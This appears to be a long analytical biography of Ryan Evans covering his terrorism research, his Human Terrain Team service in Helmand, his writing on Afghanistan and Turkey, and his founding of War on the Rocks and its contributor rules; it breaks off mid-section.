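# Ryan Evans: from Afghanistan fieldwork to founding War on the Rocks

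## Studies and think-tank posts

Ryan Evans is an American editor and publisher. In 2013 he founded War on the Rocks, an online outlet for articles and podcasts on strategy, defense and foreign affairs. He had previously researched terrorism and war in several posts in London and Washington, and spent nine months in Afghanistan as a civilian social scientist for the US Army.

War studies is the academic study of war through history, politics and social science, and also the name of the department at King's College London where Evans took a master's degree. A think tank is an organization that researches public policy and tries to get officials to use its work, usually with money from donors, foundations or governments. Counterinsurgency is a campaign to defeat an armed rebellion, partly by winning the population's support or consent. In *The Micro-Level of Civil War* (2012), Evans quoted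 the official counterinsurgency mission of the American-led force in Afghanistan, which was to weaken the insurgents, build up the Afghan army and police, and improve government and the economy.

### Loyola and King's College London

Evans studied at Loyola University Chicago but did not meet Professor John Allen "Jay" Williams, a retired naval officer who wrote on relations between soldiers and civilian government, until the final semester. In a 2016 questionnaire, The Strategy Bridge's *#Monday Musings*, Evans named Williams as the greatest intellectual influence and credited him with lessons in humility and civil debate. By Evans's own account, Williams's influence also led to the decisions to go to graduate school, work in Afghanistan and start War on the Rocks. Evans had already called Williams "my mentor" in *5 Questions with Ryan Evans on WOTR, Afghanistan, and Local Watering Holes*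 (Amble, 2014), while listing the site's prominent supporters in response to a question about whether it had lived up to expectations.

In the questionnaire, Evans also said that people who want to make foreign policy should first spend time in the field, in uniform or out of it, because that is where neat ideas fail. They also need long, disciplined study, which he said "keeps us from being trapped by our own anecdotes." He thought op-eds and think-tank talks should come later.

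After graduating in 2005 with an interest in federal law enforcement, Evans moved to Washington to research Islamist groups, according to a 2017 profile by Nieman Lab, which covers the news business. He then took a master's degree at King's. Nieman Lab lists the subject as intelligence and international security, while other profiles list it as war studies, the name of the department.

### Al Qaeda's middle managers

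Evans's first think-tank post on record was at the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation and Political Violence (ICSR) at King's. Peter Neumann, a professor of security studies, founded the centre in early 2008, so Evans worked there sometime between then and leaving for Afghanistan in 2010.

The main product of this period was *Locating Al Qaeda's Center of Gravity* (Neumann, Evans and Pantucci, 2011), an article on how Al Qaeda worked. In 2008 two prominent scholars of terrorism, Marc Sageman and Bruce Hoffman, had quarreled in public over who directed the group's attacks. Sageman held that local groups now acted on their own initiative. Hoffman replied that the leaders had regrouped in Pakistan's tribal areas and that many European plots led back to them. Neumann, Evans and Pantucci thought both men had overlooked the people between the leaders and the local groups. They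 placed Al Qaeda's "center of gravity" among its middle managers, using the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the point on which an enemy's whole effort depends.

A middle manager, in this sense, is an experienced militant who has contacts in the top leadership but lives away from the battlefield, often in a Western country, raising money and building a network. Middle managers know both the leaders and the volunteers. The leaders had camps and a strategy but no safe way to find and vet volunteers in Europe, and the volunteers had little besides enthusiasm. Without a middle manager, neither group could do much.

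Neumann and colleagues tested this on three cases, asking in each what would probably have happened without the middle manager. Their German case is the most persuasive because it comes close to a before-and-after comparison. Bekkay Harrach, a former student from Bonn, traveled to the West Bank in 2003 and later tried to join the insurgency in Iraq, but he did not reach Al Qaeda on either trip. In late 2006 he met an aide of Aleem Nasir, who was supplying the group with cash and equipment from Germany. Nasir questioned Harrach at length and wrote him a letter of introduction. By the summer of 2007 Harrach was working for Al Qaeda's chief explosives expert.

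The authors admitted that they had only three cases, all from the West and all from 2003 or later. They replied that Sageman himself had counted only 39 Al Qaeda-related plots in the West since September 2001, so three was a less trivial share than it looked. A more serious problem is that they picked cases in which a middle manager was plainly at work. Such cases cannot show how many groups managed without one, and Sageman's argument depended on that question. Their advice that governments give much higher priority to catching these go-betweens is sensible on the evidence they had, but it relies on a remark by General Stanley McChrystal about insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, which they applied to terrorist networks in Europe.

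The journal published the article in October 2011, but the research is older. The article describes a Belgian trial in March 2010 as upcoming and Osama bin Laden, whom American forces killed in May 2011, as alive. Evans therefore did this desk research before he went to Afghanistan, using court records, official inquiries and press reports. By 2010, Evans told Nieman Lab, "I was tired of writing about what other people were doing."

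### Helmand and the Taliban talks

After his deployment to Helmand Province, Evans returned to Washington and became a research fellow at the Center for National Policy. During that period, he published *The Micro-Level of Civil War* in the September 2012 issue of the CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. He argued that people in central Helmand mostly fought over land, water, opium and old feuds, and chose sides based on where their enemies stood and who could supply weapons, money or protection. He was disputing the usual picture of the war, in which the Afghan government and its allies fought the Taliban over the country's future.

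National politics still mattered in this account because it upset local arrangements. The communists who seized power in 1978 attacked the khans, the big landholders who settled disputes and dealt with the state on their communities' behalf. Ambitious rivals then turned on the weakened khans, and families and tribes split among the national resistance parties, largely to get the arms those parties could provide.

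Evans saw the same logic after 2001. The government in Kabul recognized only its own land deeds and customary ones from before 1975, which left most farmers in Helmand without legal title. A family that had worked a field for twenty years could be treated as squatters, and so had reason to welcome Taliban protection whatever it thought of the Taliban's aims. Poppy eradication had a similar effect, destroying about three percent of the yearly crop and making enemies of the farmers who lost theirs. When Sher Mohammad Akhundzada lost the governorship in 2006, he claimed to have sent 3,000 of his men over to the Taliban, his former enemy. Evans read this as a way to keep the men paid and the patronage network intact.

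If this is right, a counterinsurgency campaign that simply backs the government takes sides in dozens of private quarrels, and a peace deal between Kabul and the Taliban leadership settles few of them. Evans based the article partly on his own interviews with farmers, merchants, elders, security officials and militia leaders, evidence of a kind the Al Qaeda article lacked. But he cited the interviews only by place and month, and Afghans talking to a researcher from a foreign army may have had good reasons to present a rebellion as a land dispute. Still, *Hidden Hands* (2023), a later study of the Helmand campaign, also describes many layers of conflict and finds that Western counterinsurgents unwittingly fed the violence.

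Parts of this analysis were meant for a longer report on negotiations, which appeared in June 2013. *Talking to the Taliban* (Bew, Evans and colleagues, 2013) argued that talks had become Western policy "by osmosis" as hopes of a military victory faded, though it did not object to talks as such. It also argued that nobody had settled what the talks were for. Some officials wanted to lure away ordinary fighters, some to split the movement, and others to strengthen its moderates or bargain directly with its leaders. Several of these efforts ran at once, although splitting the movement conflicted with making a deal with its leaders.

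The report's historical comparison was with the Soviet Union, which had also turned to negotiation when it could not win. Moscow lost leverage once it announced its withdrawal. The Geneva Accords of 1988 left out the leaders of the Afghan resistance, and Pakistan broke its promise not to interfere. Bew and colleagues drew four lessons:

- one actor should own the process;
- all the main parties to the conflict should take part;
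- the talks need a stated purpose;
- negotiators should represent the many Afghans who supported no armed faction.

When the report was published, the United States had just announced direct talks with the Taliban in Qatar, as ICSR noted at the time. The talks stalled almost at once, chiefly because the Afghan government objected to being sidelined, as Bezhan of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reported when introducing an interview with Evans. The United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in 2020 without the Afghan government, and the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 as the last foreign troops were leaving. The report's warnings about Afghan ownership and about bargaining while withdrawing have held up well.

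### Turkey, fellowships and teaching

By the time the report came out, Evans had become assistant director of the Center for the National Interest, a Washington foreign-policy think tank. *Ryan Evans*, a 2014 biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, also lists a CNAS fellowship for younger national-security professionals and a course on Islamist politics at Johns Hopkins University. Evans was also a fellow of the Inter-University Seminar on Armed Forces and Society, and by late 2016 had lectured at West Point, the US Army War College and several universities.

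Evans's other subject in these years was Turkey. In September and October 2014 he published four essays with the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, beginning with *Turkey's Shifting Strategic Culture*. Strategic culture means the habits of thought about force and national goals that a country's leaders draw from its history, geography and institutions. Evans argued that Turkey had two strategic cultures, each belonging to a different elite.

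The republican culture came out of the collapse of the Ottoman Empire. The Treaty of Sèvres of 1920 would have partitioned Anatolia, the Turkish heartland, and the officers and officials who built the republic never forgot it. In the essay on their outlook, Evans listed its features as an insistence on a single national identity, distrust of foreign powers, and reluctance to enter other countries' wars. Adherents of the neo-Ottoman culture, by contrast, took pride in the imperial past, tolerated more ethnic and religious variety at home, and wanted Turkey to lead the Middle East and even intervene there.

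Evans traces the shift to changes that began under the generals who seized power in 1980. Although they meant to protect the secular republic, they encouraged Islam as a barrier against the far left, which they feared most. Turgut Özal, who ran economic policy under them and later became prime minister and president, opened the economy, and wealth grew outside the circles close to the state. Religious politicians gained from both changes, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party, which has governed since the 2002 elections, built on them.

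The closing essay applied the scheme to current events. In 2014, Turkey could accept military help for Iraq's Kurds but resisted arming the Syrian Kurds besieged in Kobane, whose main party had ties to Kurdish insurgents inside Turkey. Evans saw this as a collision between the two cultures. The essay's lesson for Washington was that Turkey had been a difficult ally long before Erdoğan and that presidential charm would not change that.

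The series is a good introduction to Turkish history for American readers. Evans acknowledged a heavy debt to the scholar Malik Mufti, who had already contrasted a republican with an "imperial" strategic culture. The series is weaker as an explanation, because an analyst can assign a bold move to one culture and a cautious move to the other, and it is hard to say what Turkey could have done that would count against the theory. Evans's own examples fit the theory poorly. Turkey seized northern Cyprus in 1974, for instance, when the supposedly cautious republican culture was dominant. Scholars still use the concept of neo-Ottomanism. E-International Relations' *Neo-Ottomanism as Civilizational Nationalism* (2026) puts more weight on its domestic use, as a language that helped Erdoğan sideline secularists and centralize power.

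Two details from these years are less certain. Evans was certainly a doctoral candidate in war studies at King's, as the 2012 article and the 2013 report both state, and the CNAS biography has the doctorate still under way in 2014. The World Policy Conference's *Ryan Evans* (2016), a biography for its November conference, lists only the master's degree and calls Evans a "recovering academic," so Evans had very probably given up the doctorate by then. Nieman Lab also reports a post at the Center for Naval Analyses, the US Navy's federally funded research center, but none of the biographies from 2012 to 2016 includes it. InfluenceWatch repeats the claim, citing Nieman Lab. The post may be a mix-up with CNAS, which has a very similar name and initials, and it does not belong in a list of Evans's jobs without better evidence.

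### The complaint about think tanks

Evans left the Center for the National Interest to run War on the Rocks full-time, and by October 2015 was describing the think-tank model as slow and burdened by its dependence on nonprofit funding. "With think tanks, you spend a lot of time raising money to execute," Evans said in Rob Kunzig's *The World Doesn't Need More Defense Journalists* (2015), a Morning Consult profile. At War on the Rocks, Evans said, "we just execute." A later biography for a talk at King's College London includes the joke that Evans worked at think tanks when "young and didn't know any better."

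Evans's own work gives some support to the charge of slowness. In September 2012 he described the Taliban report as forthcoming, and it took nine more months to appear, although the date of withdrawal from the war was already fixed. A speaker at the Quincy Institute's 2025 panel *Think Tank Funding in America* said that short-term funding tied to particular projects often limits a think tank's independence, and that the form of the funding matters more than who provides it. That complaint is related, but it is more about independence than about time lost to fundraising. Evans still had to raise money after leaving. Kunzig's profile also mentions a crowdfunding campaign for War on the Rocks and meetings with investors. The difference may be that a think-tank researcher often needs the grant before the project can start, while an editor can publish an article today and look for money afterwards.

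These positions also helped Evans build War on the Rocks. Evans made the first two podcast episodes while a fellow at the Center for National Policy, and kept the job at the Center for the National Interest while the site was still a sideline. Colleagues from the London centre became involved in the site. On July 8, 2013, which Evans treats as the site's birthday, Evans and Neumann presented the Taliban report at the New America Foundation, a think tank that had helped to publish it. In a post about the event the next day, *Talking to the Taliban*, Evans (2013) listed Neumann as a War on the Rocks contributor and John Bew, the report's lead author, as a contributing editor.

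## The Human Terrain Team in Helmand, 2010 to 2011

The Human Terrain System was a US Army program that sent social scientists to advise military units in Iraq and Afghanistan. "Human terrain" meant the beliefs, values and social ties of the local population. The social scientists worked in Human Terrain Teams, small groups of soldiers and civilians each attached to a brigade of about 3,000. Evans belonged to one in Helmand Province, in southern Afghanistan, from November 2010 to August 2011. *Mapping Afghanistan's Human Terrain* (Case, 2010), a news story by an Army sergeant, likened the program's analysts to mapmakers who worked by talking to people.

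### How the program worked

The Army began building the program in 2006 because its commanders had a weak grasp of local culture. A research office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, oversaw the early work, according to *Human Terrain System* (2006), an article in the journal Military Review. Evans names two founders, the anthropologist Montgomery McFate and the former Army officer Steve Fondacaro. Newsweek (2013) reported competing claims to credit. Don Smith, the reserve captain who first managed the program, said he had come up with the idea at his kitchen table, while Fondacaro said he was the one who pushed to send the scientists into war zones.

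The program belonged to the Training and Doctrine Command, which is responsible for the Army's training and manuals, and reported to its intelligence staff. Sims, in *The Human Terrain System* (2015), a US Army War College history, dates the first deployment to February 7, 2007, when a team of five joined a brigade in Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. This was meant as a trial, but the program soon grew to 31 teams across Iraq and Afghanistan. It cost as much as $800 million before it closed in 2014, according to Price (2017), in *Human Terrain at the Crossroads*. Each team had five to nine members: a leader, usually a serving or retired officer; one or two academic social scientists; several analysts who gathered information in the field; and one or two data managers.

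Brigades already had civil affairs teams, which planned building and farming projects, and psychological operations teams, which delivered messages to the population. Sims explains that a Human Terrain Team was supposed to do research among civilians and report directly to the brigade's staff, who could then change their plans. It was also supposed to pass on what it knew when one brigade replaced another.

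In *The Truth About Human Terrain Teams*, Davies (2013) gives two examples of how this could work. One team member traced a network of irrigation workers that a district's economy depended on, and persuaded the unit to stop interfering with the water. Another found that buying building material for a base was driving up local prices so sharply that residents thought the soldiers were trying to starve them. Both findings led to changes throughout the command. But Davies also reports that many teams spent their time compiling basic village profiles and rarely gave brigades the deeper analysis they had expected, which one commander compared to fighting a forest fire with a squirt gun.

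### Evans's deployment

Evans joined after finishing his master's degree and doing research on terrorism in London. A contracting company hired him and told him to report to Fort Leavenworth for training. He then moved onto the government payroll and went to Afghanistan as a civilian employee of the Department of the Army. He was never a soldier, though short biographies can give that impression by saying that he "served" or "deployed" with a US Army team. The teams' appearance probably added to the confusion, since Davies describes their civilians as working armed and in uniform.

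The team worked with Task Force Helmand, a British-led brigade that included Danish troops. According to the UK government's *Helmand Annual Review 2010* (2011), the campaign's overall goal was for the population to increasingly reject the insurgency and support the Afghan government. Evans's job was to help British and Danish officers understand that population. He lived mostly at the main base in Lashkar Gah, the provincial capital, first in an eight-man tent and, after it flooded, in a condemned concrete building. In *Sorrow, Memory, and the End of the Helmand Campaign*, a November 2014 essay, Evans recalls constant briefings, coffee with the brigade's staff officers, foot patrols, and many cups of tea with farmers and village leaders.

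Sims's history opens with one of those patrols. In the spring of 2011, Evans was crossing a wheat field in Babaji with a company of the Royal Highland Fusiliers, who were avoiding the footpaths because insurgents might have mined them. An angry Afghan man shouted that the British had told farmers to grow wheat instead of poppy and were now walking through the wheat. Insurgents had held Babaji until a few months earlier, so its farmers had missed the seed and fertilizer handed out the previous year in return for giving up opium.

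Evans says he interviewed hundreds of Afghans about security. Many resented the foreigners' raids and armored vehicles, but by his account they thought far better of foreign troops than of their own police, and most feared what would happen when the troops left. Evans was working for the armed foreign force he was asking about, which must have affected some of the answers.

Evans drew on the same interviews for *The Micro-Level of Civil War*, which traces some of Helmand's land disputes to a large irrigation project that the United States paid for in the Helmand valley from the 1950s to the early 1970s. Settlers from across Afghanistan moved onto the new land, and many of the poorer ones later backed the communists, who promised them a share of what the older tribes held. Evans also describes a settlement near Lashkar Gah that began as a refugee camp. The city's former mayor wanted the land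 and allegedly sent police to destroy homes there.

Within three months of coming home, Evans was blaming such local disputes for the violence. He spoke at a London seminar, summarized in ICSR's *Counter-Insurgency in Helmand and Beyond* (2011), alongside Lieutenant Colonel Dougie Graham, who had commanded the Fusiliers around Lashkar Gah. Both men said that the standard rules of counterinsurgency, such as using little force and working closely with civilian agencies, were only "entry tickets" and did not guarantee success. Later scholarship supports Evans's view that these conflicts mattered. *The Unknown Enemy* (2020) reports the scholar Theo Farrell's judgment that Western forces' inability to understand Helmand's conflicts helped make success impossible.

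### The seven faults

The program ended in September 2014, but this did not become public until the following June. USA Today's account focused on fraud, harassment and the anthropologists' complaints. Evans thought the reporter should have talked to people who had worked on the teams, and he talked to some himself for *The Seven Deadly Sins of the Human Terrain System*, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute published in 2015.

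Evans's list begins with the decision to present the program as anthropology, which provoked a profession already hostile to the wars. The label was also inaccurate. The teams drew on historians and many kinds of social scientist, and they did not have time for the long stays in a community that ethnography requires. A 2010 assessment supports Evans on staffing, since it found very few anthropologists in the program.

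The leaders' next fault was denying that this was intelligence work. Evans defines intelligence as information that an institution gathers and analyzes to help make decisions, which plainly covers what the teams did. The administrative evidence is also strong. The program sat under an intelligence staff, an Army budget document labeled it a military intelligence program, and Evans's own job was in the Pentagon's personnel system for civilian intelligence workers. His team worked closely with the brigade's intelligence section.

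Evans's interview for the job consisted of two ten-minute phone calls, and as far as he knew, nobody contacted his references. His fellow recruits included one man who hoped to build a doll factory in Afghanistan and another who wanted to introduce Christianity there. At Fort Leavenworth, recruits learned that the promised move to government employment required a separate job application and that they would be sent home if it failed. Some had already sold their houses. The process removed most of the Afghan-Americans and Iraqi-Americans, as well as an Oxford graduate whose university the Army did not recognize, but it kept some of the worst harassers. In *Hundreds of Army Social Scientists Unqualified, Former Boss Says*, a Wired story from December 2010, the program's former director estimated that more than a third of the researchers should never have joined.

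Evans blames the Army for this because it wrote the contract badly. Davies (2016), in *Institutional Failure*, puts more of the blame on the contractor, BAE Systems, for supplying "warm bodies" to meet its obligations. The two explanations are compatible, since a contractor rewarded for the number of people it supplies will tend to put filling posts ahead of finding suitable people.

Training lasted five and a half months, and Evans considered about two weeks of it useful. The schedule changed daily and there was far too little language teaching. The trainees lived in good hotels and had rental cars, all at public expense. Most learned where they were going only a couple of weeks before they left, so they could not study the district they would advise on, and people who already knew one part of Afghanistan could easily end up in another.

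Until at least late 2010, the program gave trainees no practical weapons instruction and left that to the brigades. Evans paid for a private shooting course in Oklahoma while on leave, and he carried a pistol on most missions. An unnamed colleague told him of "qualifying" on a rifle in Afghanistan by firing at a house thought to hold a sniper. Three team members died in the two wars, according to Pacific Standard's *Social Scientists Under Fire*. Evans notes that more rigorous training began soon after his own ended.

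His sixth complaint, about leadership and organizational culture, has the least evidence behind it. Evans says that managers seemed not to care about their people and that weak accountability made sexual harassment worse, but he gives no cases. Davies describes one case about management. A brigade commander in Afghanistan expelled a team leader from his base for wrecking a team that had been working well. A few years later the program sent the same man back to lead another team, whose members wrote a 17-page critique of him. He stayed, and they quit or were moved elsewhere.

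Finally, Evans faults the program's promoters for claiming it would make counterinsurgency work, which no team could do. At best, a team helped its brigade understand its area better. Evans thinks many teams did this, but that the inflated promise hid their successes.

Evans's essay is convincing about what a recruit experienced in the program in 2010, and other sources confirm most of the details. It is less reliable about later years. Davies cites a former personnel manager, Clifton Green, who described stricter hiring and better management after 2010 and a sharp fall in dismissals by 2013. Evans also tries to explain why the program failed, but the faults he describes may not have ended it. Davies and an Army spokesman both said it closed because the Army no longer had ordinary combat brigades in Afghanistan that needed teams. Davies had helped write a favorable study of the teams and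 was arguing with their critics, but the timing fits this explanation.

Evans's list also leaves out the possibility that the idea would have been hard to carry out even under good managers. Sims found that teams in both countries had trouble producing reliable research quickly enough and getting brigade staffs to use such local detail. *All our eggs in a broken basket*, an article on the US Army's website, warns that the money spent on the program came at the expense of teaching soldiers to understand foreign cultures themselves.

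### The anthropologists' objections

The American Anthropological Association had objected to the program well before Evans joined it. In October 2007 its executive board called the program "an unacceptable application of anthropological expertise." The board based its objection on a field researcher's ordinary duties to be open about the purpose of the research, obtain free consent and avoid harming the people studied. A researcher who arrives with an armed patrol may look like a soldier, and a villager may not feel free to refuse an interview. The researcher has obligations to the brigade as well as to the villager, and the brigade might use the villager's answers to choose targets. The board also feared that people elsewhere would become suspicious of anthropologists who had nothing to do with the program.

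An association commission followed with a 73-page report in 2009. The commission concluded that research is no longer legitimate anthropology when military missions determine the questions, no outside body reviews the work, and the setting may be coercive.

Evans replied that the program was intelligence work and should never have claimed to be anything else. This addresses how the program was labeled and the association's complaint about the use of its discipline's name, but it does much less to address the problem of villagers' consent. A political scientist questioning villagers beside a patrol faces the same problem as an anthropologist, which Evans does not discuss. His argument also supports part of the critics' case, because the 2009 commission had pointed out that the program sat inside an intelligence organization and that its data would probably reach military intelligence.

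Evans says flatly that teams like his took no part in lethal targeting. Davies reports that some commanders asked for such help and that the teams refused. He also accuses the anthropologists of alleging harm to civilians without evidence. That is a fair challenge, but outsiders had little chance to find evidence because, as Price notes, the program restricted almost all of its material to official use and classified much of it as secret. A team also could not control what a brigade later did with a report.

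### What the four studies found

Evans supports his claim that many teams were valuable by citing "four authoritative studies." Davies identifies them and summarizes their findings:

- Faculty from the US Military Academy at West Point visited teams in Iraq and wrote an unpublished report in 2008. Commanders and staff told them that they appreciated the outside perspective, and some team members had earned enough trust to become special advisers.
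- The Center for Naval Analyses produced an assessment for Congress in 2010. It asked commanders what the teams had contributed and sorted the staff by academic field. Most of the commanders valued their teams.
- The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, collected a very large set of interviews for a draft report in December 2011. It too found that most commanders valued their teams.
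- Researchers at the National Defense University, Davies among them, published a book in 2013 on the early teams in Afghanistan. They combined their own interviews with the commanders' assessments from the other three studies, and found that a large majority rated the teams effective.

The last of these four studies reused the evidence of the first three, so it is not an independent confirmation. All four also depend heavily on commanders' opinions. Commanders can say whether a team was helpful, but their opinions do not show that a brigade with a team did better than one without. Davies himself calls commanders' views too narrow a measure and reports that team members judged their own teams much more harshly. He adds that the naval center had little time with the program and that the program refused the university's researchers direct access.

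The National Defense University's researchers also wrote that the teams collectively "were unable to make a major contribution to the counterinsurgency effort." Davies objects that USA Today quoted this without explaining that it was part of a criticism of the Army as a whole. The statement is consistent with the favorable ratings, since a team could be useful to its brigade in a campaign that was failing. Evans claims roughly this, and the four studies are good enough to support it.

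### From the surge to "spectacular failure"

In late 2009 President Barack Obama decided to send more troops to Afghanistan, and civilians went with them to help rebuild the country. Evans told Kunzig in 2015 that he "believed in the surge" when he went and expected it to transform Afghan society. Four months into his tour, he decided that the campaign rested on false assumptions and that no amount of success on the ground would achieve its larger goals. He did not renew his contract.

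Evans (2011), in *COIN is Dead, Long Live the COIN*, accepted that the Afghan campaign was failing and that large counterinsurgency (COIN) efforts like it were probably finished. He still wanted the armed forces to keep the skills, because smaller efforts continued elsewhere and enemies would go on choosing insurgency. *It's Time We Move Beyond COIN* (2011), a reply in Small Wars Journal three days later, argued that Evans had missed the flaw in the strategy itself, which required more time, money and public patience than the country had. Evans later came closer to this view of Afghanistan. In *Counterinsurgency was never about Afghanistan*, Evans (2013) called both Iraq and Afghanistan strategic defeats and complained that the American debate was really about the future of the US military.

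Soon after coming home, Evans argued that most NATO forces should leave by the spring of 2013 and a smaller force should stay. In February 2014 he told Amble that this force should be at least 10,000 American and allied troops, plus contractors. They would pursue terrorists, gather intelligence, and train Afghan forces and give them air support. Evans no longer expected this force to stabilize Afghanistan, and thought the country's instability was likely and manageable. He worried more about Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons, a larger population and militant groups with ambitions abroad.

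By November 2014, when NATO's combat mission in Helmand ended, Evans was writing that the province was more violent than before the surge and that Western troops should never have gone there in such numbers. He expected many of their bases to fall to insurgents. The Taliban took Lashkar Gah in August 2021.

In *Read This If You Want to Sound Smart on National Security*, a 2019 Bloomberg Opinion interview, Evans told Harshaw that the war had been "a spectacular failure across three presidents" and that it was long past time to withdraw most American forces. His position had changed since 2014, but less than it first appears, because he had wanted most of the troops out since 2011 and had already given up on remaking the country. By 2019 he seems to have lost patience with the limited mission, which had run for more than four years while officials kept announcing new policies that he considered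 more of the same.

In the 2014 essay Evans called the United States "overstretched" and ranked Helmand's stability as a far lower priority than China, Russia, the war in Syria and Iraq, and Mexico's drug cartels. He told Harshaw that the country was "nearly hopelessly overcommitted" and blamed a foreign-policy establishment in Washington that could not refuse a task. He wanted allies and partners to take on more, above all Japan, Australia and India, and a stronger State Department so that policy would rely less on military operations. His example of an ally doing this well was France's campaign against jihadists in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. It is now a poor example, because French troops left Mali in 2022 and Burkina Faso and Niger in 2023 after military governments there turned against them.

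## Founding War on the Rocks and paying for it

War on the Rocks began with the two podcast episodes Evans made at the Center for National Policy, one on cyberwar and one on jihadism in East Africa. In *War on the Rocks 1st Anniversary Note*, Evans (2014) recalled that the think tank was "ambivalent" about the project. He told Amble that he decided to build something more ambitious between leaving that job and starting at the Center for the National Interest.

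### From podcast to publication

Evans was learning a great deal, usually over drinks, from people who had served in the military or government or had studied war for years, but he rarely saw them in print. Then 29 or 30, he complained of gossip and snark, which he called the "People Magazine-ization" of the subject, and of "a bunch of twentysomethings with an Internet connection" who wrote about countries they had neither visited nor studied. He told Nieman Lab that magazines such as Foreign Policy sold advertising, so they needed a mass audience and had stopped writing for people who worked in the field.

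The name has two meanings. Many of the conversations behind the site took place over whiskey, and Evans was "on the rocks" himself after Afghanistan, according to Kunzig's profile.

John Amble was an Army intelligence officer when he and Evans met in Afghanistan. He was a guest on the East Africa episode, was one of the first people Evans asked to join the new site, and was its managing editor by early 2014. Kunzig calls him a co-founder, but the site's author notes call Evans the founder. Evans's anniversary note lists Amble first among five friends and colleagues he pitched the idea to. Amble was clearly an early partner, but Evans had the idea and did the recruiting. Frank Hoffman, a defense scholar who joined soon after, wrote the mission statement. He thought American policy and military operations had become disconnected, and hoped the site would help reconnect them.

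The site opened on July 8, 2013. Its first article was a book review by Admiral James Stavridis, who had recently been NATO's top military commander. A podcast with three of the site's contributors appeared the same day. The review mattered mainly because a famous admiral had agreed to write for a new site with no readers. Small Wars Journal's *War On The Rocks Launched Today* (2013) called the site "highly promising."

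In *Introducing War on the Rocks* (2013), Evans promised to cover foreign policy "through a realist lens." Realists hold that states act mainly on power and interest. His example was Lord Castlereagh, later Britain's foreign secretary, who warned in 1792 that Europe's governments would give an independent Ireland little attention because it would lack power. Evans applied the label loosely. A year later he defined realism as "the study of human relations with a focus on power and strategy," a definition broad enough that few people in the field would reject it.

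Evans expected the site to remain a hobby. He changed his mind when General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the highest-ranking American officer, chose it for his first podcast interview. The interview dates from February 2014, though some accounts place it in late 2013, when, according to Nieman Lab, Dempsey approached Evans. War on the Rocks published the interview, Evans and Fritz's *A Conversation with the Chairman*, on February 25, 2014, and the site's introduction to a later podcast, *Gen. (ret.) Martin E. Dempsey on Following and Leading* (2020), also places it in early 2014.

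In the most interesting exchange, Evans asked how the textbook scheme of matching ends, ways and means compares with strategy-making at the highest level. Dempsey answered that officials talk that way mostly in budget season, and discuss choices and their consequences for the rest of the year. Evans was a friendly interviewer, and invited Dempsey and co-host Jason Fritz, both West Point graduates, to swap favorite stories about the academy.

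### The experience rule

In the launch note, Evans said that experience set the site apart. Years of study counted as experience, since the writers would be scholars of war, people who had served or worked in war zones, and some who had done both. He said the regular contributors included ten combat veterans, as well as former diplomats and intelligence professionals. He repeated the claim about experience nine days later in *Thank you to our readers, Welcome to new contributors* (2013), where he introduced three new writers, all researchers.

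This is still the rule, though the site now spells it out. Under War on the Rocks' *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*, as they stood in August 2026, authors should have personal experience of the subject they write about. The editors most readily recognize three kinds:

- military service;
- a career in government, with internships excluded;
- a record of peer-reviewed academic publication.

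Long periods abroad studying an issue or working on it, for example as a journalist or for an aid group, can also qualify. The site no longer considers doctoral candidates or other students unless they have relevant experience outside the university. With the master's degree and research job he had before going to Helmand, Evans would probably have struggled to be accepted.

The editors reject about 95 percent of pitches and submissions. They say most of these fail because the writers did not follow the guidelines, so the rejection rate only partly reflects how strictly the editors apply the experience rule.

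The rule helps a small staff sort many pitches quickly, because a writer's career is easier to check than their judgment. Writers with experience may also know things that are hard to learn from outside, such as how a promotion board really treats a favored officer. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, Evans said at a Naval War College seminar that people with military and government experience, and people who had studied an issue seriously, "aren't actually the ones that end up in positions of responsibility." He wanted them to speak up and change policy.

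Some readers liked the rule because they specifically valued combat experience. In War on the Rocks' *Strategy and Alcohol in One Stop*, a donor praised the contributors for having "fired shots in anger" and dismissed experts who had never heard one. Evans has never set that standard for contributors, and he would not meet it himself.

### The insider objection

A rule that favors people with careers in the military, government and universities also favors those institutions' worldview. These people may depend on the institutions for pensions, contracts or their next job. Experience also doesn't guarantee good judgment. Experienced officers and officials planned the Helmand campaign, which Evans came to regard as a failure.

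Experts who write about their own institutions are unlikely to expose everything that a reporter might, and War on the Rocks publishes no reporting or leaked documents. "The world doesn't need more defense journalists," Evans told Kunzig, because it needs experts. The banner that now runs above the site's articles reads "For insiders. By insiders." Its guidelines tell authors to pitch articles themselves but let staff pitch for senior military and political leaders.

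The harshest version of the charge comes from datarepublican, in *The Blob Eats Its Own* (2026), a newsletter essay sympathetic to the Trump administration's plans for military education. "The Blob" is a nickname for Washington's foreign-policy establishment. The essay argues that Evans founded the site to challenge this establishment and that the site then became part of it. As evidence, datarepublican cites:

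- the open letter against Donald Trump that the site published in March 2016, signed by 122 Republicans who worked on national security;
- a senior editor who was also a program officer at a foundation that funds think tanks whose staff write for the site;
- the removal of the words "realist lens" from the site's description of itself in March 2022;
- the lack of a published policy on conflicts of interest.

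The last point is the strongest, because if a site selects writers for their ties to institutions, readers need to know what those ties are. The complaint about the editor is weaker, because datarepublican concedes that no document shows her favoring anyone. The claim that the site declined is weaker still. It relies on comparing four early headlines with four later ones, and on describing the founding as a revolt against the establishment, which the launch note does not support. Evans promised "people of many opinions from all party stripes," with a recent NATO commander as the first author.

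Evans's best reply came before this essay, in the anniversary note, where he wrote that the site's writers shared a starting point in power and interests but disagreed about what to do. Some wanted a hard response to Russia over Ukraine and others wanted restraint, and they were just as divided over Iraq. If they all agreed, he added, the site would be "boring and not useful." This is a good answer to the charge of a party line but not to the complaint about who gets to speak, since people with similar careers can disagree about Ukraine and still share assumptions that an outsider would question. The current guidelines address one form of favoritism by telling writers not to send pitches to Evans, who "does not personally expedite the process for anyone."

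### Colonel "Ned Stark"

*A Call for Senior Officer Reform in the Air Force* (Stark, 2018) is a good test of both the rule and the objection, because Stark was an insider attacking the system that had promoted him. He wrote that senior officers began to pick out "high-potential" captains and had all but decided which of them would become generals by the time they made major. At that stage, officers might be leading fewer than 30 people and were more than a decade away from the jobs they were being chosen for.

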